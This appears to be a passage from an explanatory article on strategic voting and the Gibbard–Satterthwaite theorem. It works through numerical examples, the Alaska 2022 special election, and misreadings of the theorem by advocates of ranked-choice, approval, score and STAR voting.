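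### Safe and unsafe lies

A voter who knows that voting dishonestly could help her may still hesitate because she doesn't know how many like-minded voters will do the same. In *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, Slinko and White (2008) assume that voters know each other's preferences but cannot coordinate. They call a strategic vote safe if it can give voters with the same preferences a better result than honest voting when enough of them cast it, and never gives them a worse one, however many cast it.

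In one of their examples, 94 voters use a Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Ranking | *a b c* | *a c b* | *b a c* | *b c a* | *c a b* | *c b a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

If everyone votes honestly, *b* has 99 points, *a* has 96 and *c* has 87. The 17 voters who rank *a b c* could help *a* by falsely ranking *b* last. If between four and eight of them do this, *a* wins. But if ten or more do it, *c*, their last choice, gains enough points to win.

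The 15 voters who rank *a c b* can safely submit *c a b* instead. If at least 13 of them do, *c* wins, and they prefer *c* to *b*. If fewer do, the result still cannot be worse for them than *b*, because *b* is already their last choice.

Runoffs can create the same danger. Suppose four voters rank *a b c*, six rank *a c b*, seven rank *b a c* and six rank *c b a*. If everyone votes honestly, *a* and *b* reach the final and *b* wins by 13 to 10. If two of the four *a b c* voters vote for *c* in the first round, *a* meets *c* in the final and wins by 17 to 6. If all four do so, *a* is eliminated and *c*, their last choice, beats *b* by 12 to 11.

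Slinko and White prove that every ranked rule with no dictator and at least three alternatives, each of which can win, is safely manipulable in some profile. This strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in one respect, but the lie may need several voters to succeed. The theorem also doesn't show how often safe opportunities occur or how much a voter must know to recognise one. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that even if profitable lies exist for a wide range of preferences, voters with little information may be unable to use them safely.

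### How many honest votes a lie is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) compare lying with bringing more like-minded people to the polls. For each voting rule, they ask how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best lie.

One of their examples, with 13 voters, shows how much methods can differ.

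| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | *a b c d* |
| 1 | *d a b c* |
| 3 | *b c d a* |
| 3 | *c d a b* |
| 5 | *d c b a* |

Honest voting elects *d* under both instant-runoff voting and the Borda count, but the first voter can elect *c* under either method by submitting *c a b d*. Under the Borda count, *d* leads *c* by only one point, so two more honest *a b c d* ballots would also elect *c*. Under instant-runoff voting, she may need 12 more honest ballots, depending on how officials break ties, because the *a b c d* voters don't form a majority until then.

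With *n* voters and *m* candidates, a lie is worth at most *m* − 2 honest votes under the Borda count. It can be worth about half the electorate under plurality and *n* − 1 votes under instant-runoff voting. Berker and colleagues also prove that if a rule treats voters alike and allows every candidate to win, it cannot guarantee a figure below *m* − 2 for every size of electorate.

By this measure, the Borda count does much better than instant-runoff voting in large elections, although coalitions can manipulate Borda far more often in Durand's data. Both methods are manipulable in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but instant-runoff voting offers fewer opportunities to manipulate, and when there is an opportunity, a single lie can achieve much more.

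## Common misreadings that tie the theorem to one method

Electoral reform campaigners in the United States often cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem against a rival method. Americans usually call instant-runoff voting "ranked-choice voting", so readers can easily mistake a theorem about ranked ballots in general for a criticism of that one method.

### Blaming ranked-choice voting

The blogger eigentaylor cites the theorem in *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof?* to argue for approval voting and dismiss ranked-choice voting as "highly susceptible to strategy".

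Instant-runoff voting is manipulable. Take the earlier nine-voter example, with three voters ranking *a b c*, two ranking *b c a* and four ranking *c b a*. Candidate *c* wins if everyone votes honestly, but *b* wins if one of the *a b c* voters ranks *b* first.

A similar opportunity arose in Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, which eigentaylor also discusses. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, beat the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune tabulated the ballots.

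| Candidate | First choices | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 91,266 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 86,026 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – |

Of Palin's supporters, 34,049 ranked Begich second. If about 2,600 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead of him, and he would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451.

Under instant-runoff voting, a voter can even help her favourite by ranking her last choice first. Suppose seven voters rank *a b c*, four rank *b a c* and four rank *c b a*, and that when two candidates tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet drops out. If everyone votes honestly, *c* drops out and *b* beats *a* by 8 to 7. If one of the seven submits *c a b* instead, *b* drops out and *a* beats *c* by 10 to 5. Under plurality or approval voting, a voter never gains by voting for her last choice.

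But the theorem doesn't show which ranked methods are more vulnerable, and Gibbard's general theorem applies equally to plurality, approval, score and STAR voting. eigentaylor accepts that approval voting is not strategy-proof in general. Any argument for preferring it to instant-runoff voting needs other evidence, such as the kinds of strategy each method rewards.

Supporters of ranked-choice voting have made the same mistake in reverse. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) argues that an incentive to vote strategically "makes a system unworkable", and rejects approval voting, score voting and the Borda count for that reason. In FairVote's example, seven of ten voters prefer Jill and three prefer Jack. Five of Jill's supporters also approve Jack, but Jack's supporters approve only him, so Jack wins by 8 approvals to 7.

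This is a weakness of approval voting, but plurality and instant-runoff voting, which FairVote considers workable, also give voters reasons to vote strategically. FairVote in fact applies a narrower test, later-no-harm, which requires that supporting an additional, less preferred candidate can never make a voter's favourite lose.

Instant-runoff voting passes this test because it ignores a ballot's second choice until the first has been eliminated. FairVote quotes the entertainment reporter Steve Pond, who heard a producer at a party telling people to rank the producer's film first for the Best Picture Oscar and its main rival tenth. This could have worked under a Borda count, but the Academy used instant-runoff voting, so ranking the rival tenth did nothing for the producer's film.

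A method can satisfy later-no-harm without being strategy-proof, though. In the nine-voter example, the three *a b c* voters lose nothing by ranking *b* second, but they get their last choice because they rank *a* first. Under approval voting, it is always safe to support one's favourite but not always safe to add a second choice, while under instant-runoff voting the reverse is true. Campaigners for each method tend to emphasise the test it passes.

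### Exempting scores and approvals

In early 2024, the introduction to Wikipedia's article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* said that the theorem "does not apply to cardinal voting systems" such as score and STAR voting. That was correct, because the theorem concerns ranked ballots. But the introduction also said that Gibbard's theorem provides only "a weaker result" for other methods, and that, by the revelation principle, many non-trivial methods that don't use chance allow honest disclosure.

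Gibbard's theorem is more general than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Its conclusion is weaker only in that it concerns the lack of a dominant strategy rather than a voter misreporting preferences.

The revelation principle rules out the methods that Wikipedia's editors had in mind. If a score method with three or more possible winners gave every voter a dominant ballot, whatever her preferences, the revelation argument would turn it into a strategy-proof ranked rule, and both the method and the rule would have a dictator. Under the Bayesian version of the principle, honesty is best only on average.

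Editors have since removed this passage, and the introduction now says that Gibbard's proof also covers cardinal voting. Wikipedia's *Cardinal voting* says that cardinal methods "do fall under Gibbard's theorem", although an editor has marked this claim as dubious. The claim is correct for any cardinal method that meets the theorem's conditions.

*Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, by the Center for Range Voting, makes a more careful argument. It describes Gibbard's result as a theorem about rankings and omits the exception for dictators, but it accepts that score voters can sometimes gain by being dishonest. It mainly claims that with three candidates, a score voter never needs to put a candidate she likes less above one she likes more, whereas every ranked method sometimes rewards this.

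The claim about score voting is right, but the contrast with ranked methods depends on forbidding ties in the rankings. Suppose voters may rank candidates as tied, and the candidate ranked first on the most ballots wins, with a shared first place counting in full for each candidate. This is approval voting with a ranked ballot. With three candidates, a voter never needs to reverse a preference under this method either, because she can rank her top two candidates equal first. The advantage therefore comes from letting voters treat candidates as equal, which ranked ballots can also allow.

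The Center also cites its exit poll from the 2004 presidential election, in which an estimated 26% of voters who filled in a score ballot used only the highest and lowest scores. It concludes that at least 74% voted honestly or partly honestly, and contrasts this with the 2000 election, when about 90% of people who thought Ralph Nader was the best candidate voted for someone else. But the exit poll ballots did not count towards the election result, so those voters had nothing to gain from strategy. Intermediate scores don't prove honesty either, since in Smith's simulation the best score for a candidate worth 0.83 was 0.58.

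In *The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, eigentaylor calls approval voting "an interesting exception" to that theorem because it is strategy-proof when voters only like or dislike each candidate, but acknowledges that Gibbard's general theorem still applies. The exception comes from restricting voters' preferences, and under the same restriction the ranked version of approval voting just described is also strategy-proof.

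eigentaylor suggests that voters with finer preferences adopt the goal of electing anyone acceptable. Approving exactly the acceptable candidates is then always the best way to achieve it. But plurality is strategy-proof in the same sense for a voter whose only goal is to elect *a*. Someone who prefers *a* to *b* still has to decide whether to count *b* as acceptable, and she may regret either choice. eigentaylor acknowledges that voters still need strategy to make this decision.

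### Using voting records to detect strategy

Another attempt to avoid the result rests on the claim that Gibbard assumed each voter submits a single ranked list. Suppose officials instead record how each person votes over a lifetime and use a neural network to group people with similar records. If someone's ballot falls far outside their usual group, officials treat it as strategic and discard it. The argument is that Gibbard's theorem does not cover this procedure because the procedure uses far more information than a ranked list.

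Critics of the proposal have pointed out that Gibbard's general theorem does not assume ranked lists. It covers any procedure without chance in which the outcome depends on what individuals do. To see that it covers this one, let *h* stand for everything that is already settled on election day, including the voting records, the trained network and the rule for discarding ballots. The winner is then

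*g*ₕ(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ),

where *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the ballots people cast that day. For any fixed *h*, this is a game form. If at least three candidates can still win and nobody is a dictator, some voter lacks a dominant strategy for some ordering. It makes no difference how complicated the network is or how well it performs, because its output is still a function of the ballots and *h*. If the network makes random choices on the day, Gibbard's theorems about chance apply instead.

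Officials could make the filter so strict that the day's ballots no longer affect the result. Nobody would then have a reason to vote strategically that day, but past votes would decide the election, so voters would have had a reason to cast those strategically. The whole series of elections can also be treated as a single game form, in which a strategy is a plan for voting in all of them and an outcome is a list of winners.

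A simple filter shows some of the practical problems. Suppose officials accept a ballot only if it matches the voter's previous ranking or differs from it by one swap of neighbouring candidates. In the nine-voter example, a voter whose previous ranking was *a b c* can still falsely submit *b a c* and elect *b*.

The filter can also give an honest voter a new reason to lie. Suppose a voter with the record *a b c* has changed her mind and now ranks the candidates *c a b*. Officials would discard her honest ballot, because it is two swaps away from her record. If *b* leads *a* by one vote among the other voters in the final round, and ties go to *a*, she can elect *a* by submitting *a c b*, which the filter accepts.

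The proposal also assumes that strategic ballots are unusual, but they may be the norm. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?* reports that about 90% of Nader's admirers voted for someone else. If so, a network trained on their ballots might well flag the honest votes for Nader as suspicious.

Voting records could be useful if they showed that voters hold only certain kinds of preferences. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked, for example, officials could use a median rule. But this would work because preferences are limited, not because officials have the records, and past ballots are poor evidence of such a limit if people voted strategically.

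### Confusing the theorem with Arrow's

A method that avoids Arrow's theorem does not necessarily avoid Gibbard's. Readers may assume that it does because Gibbard used Arrow's theorem in his proof and because Satterthwaite found an exact correspondence, for strict rankings, between strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions.

The Borda count avoids Arrow's theorem by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives, and this violation also makes it manipulable. Instant-runoff voting violates independence too, although FairVote's *Comparing single-winner voting methods* claims that it doesn't. In the nine-voter example, the winner changes from *c* to *b* when one voter changes her ballot from *a b c* to *b a c*, although no voter's order of *b* and *c* changes. The winner also changes from *c* to *b* if losing candidate *a* withdraws, because *b* then beats *c* by 5 to 4. FairVote is right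 that instant-runoff voting satisfies a different condition, independence of clones, which concerns groups of very similar candidates.

Score voting avoids Arrow's theorem in another way, because it uses numerical scores, whereas Arrow's framework uses only voters' orderings. Adding or removing other candidates cannot change which of *b* and *c* has the higher total if voters' scores for those two stay the same, but voters may change their scores when the set of candidates changes.

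| Voter | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 15 |

Here *c* wins, and still wins if *a* withdraws and the scores stay the same. But if all three voters then give 10 to the remaining candidate they prefer and 0 to the other, *b* wins by 20 to 10. Scoring this way is a dominant strategy when only two candidates remain. Score voting therefore satisfies independence with respect to the scores on the ballots, but not necessarily with respect to the voters' preferences.

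Gibbard's theorem does not require a group ranking, independence or ranked ballots, so it can apply to methods outside Arrow's framework. Score voting is one such method, and it leaves voters without a dominant strategy.

### Concluding that all methods are equally bad

Some voting methods never reward lying, such as a majority vote between two options or electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot.

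Manipulable methods also differ in how easy they are to exploit. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* compares them by how many other voters' reports a voter must know before she can lie with a chance of gaining and no risk of losing. Suppose three voters use the median rule, and one of them likes 9 best, then 2, then 5. If the others report 2 and 5, she can gain by reporting 2, as in the earlier library example. But if she knows only one of those reports, the same lie might prevent an outcome of 9, because the remaining voter could also report 9, so she needs to know both. For any odd number of voters *n*, the median rule requires a voter to know (*n* + 1)/2 other reports, and no rule that treats voters alike and meets two other mild conditions requires more.

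Advocates of particular methods generally accept that no practical method is perfect, but some claim too much for their own. According to FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting*, ranking the candidates "frees voters from worrying about how others will vote". That would be true only if every voter had a dominant ballot, but the voters who rank *a b c* in the nine-voter example have none. Equal Vote says that strategy under STAR is not "actionable" because it helps only when several candidates are nearly tied. But under plurality, too, a single voter can change the result only in a close contest, and many people still vote strategically.

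The two organisations also rank the methods differently. FairVote calls ranked-choice voting the most resistant to strategy, while Equal Vote lists it among the methods that encourage strategy, partly because they use different measures. FairVote cites research by James Green-Armytage, who found that instant-runoff voting was rarely vulnerable to voters raising a compromise candidate. Equal Vote cites simulations by the statistician Jameson Quinn, which compare how often strategy helps a voter with how often it backfires. The ratio was about 17 to 1 for plurality, 3 to 1 for instant-runoff voting and 1 to 1 for STAR. It does not measure how often opportunities for strategy arise, so a method under which strategy helped once and backfired once in a million elections would also score 1 to 1.

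Both groups agree that plurality does worse than instant-runoff voting. A study described in JOP Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* supports this. It allows for voters' uncertainty and for strategic behaviour by others, and finds that instant-runoff voting is less susceptible to strategic voting than plurality, on average, under a wide range of assumptions. It also finds that opportunities to gain by voting strategically under instant-runoff voting may be more widespread than researchers had thought.

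Some readers conclude that the theorem makes democracy impossible. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* that if a rule is manipulable, we can never know whether voters manipulated it, so the meaning of every result is in doubt. He concluded that elections cannot reveal a popular will, but he still valued them as a way of controlling officials.

Ballots alone cannot prove what voters want. But the theorem does not show that strategic voting is common or that it decided any particular election, and surveys can provide evidence about both. Even a strategy-proof rule would not entirely remove Riker's doubt, since people can misreport their preferences even when they have nothing to gain.

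Strategic voting does not always make the result less representative, either. If the Alaskan ballots were honest, most voters with a preference between Begich and Peltola preferred Begich, as did most voters with a preference between Begich and Palin. The 2,600 Palin supporters who could have changed the result by misreporting their first choice would have elected Begich, a candidate who could beat either rival in a two-way vote.
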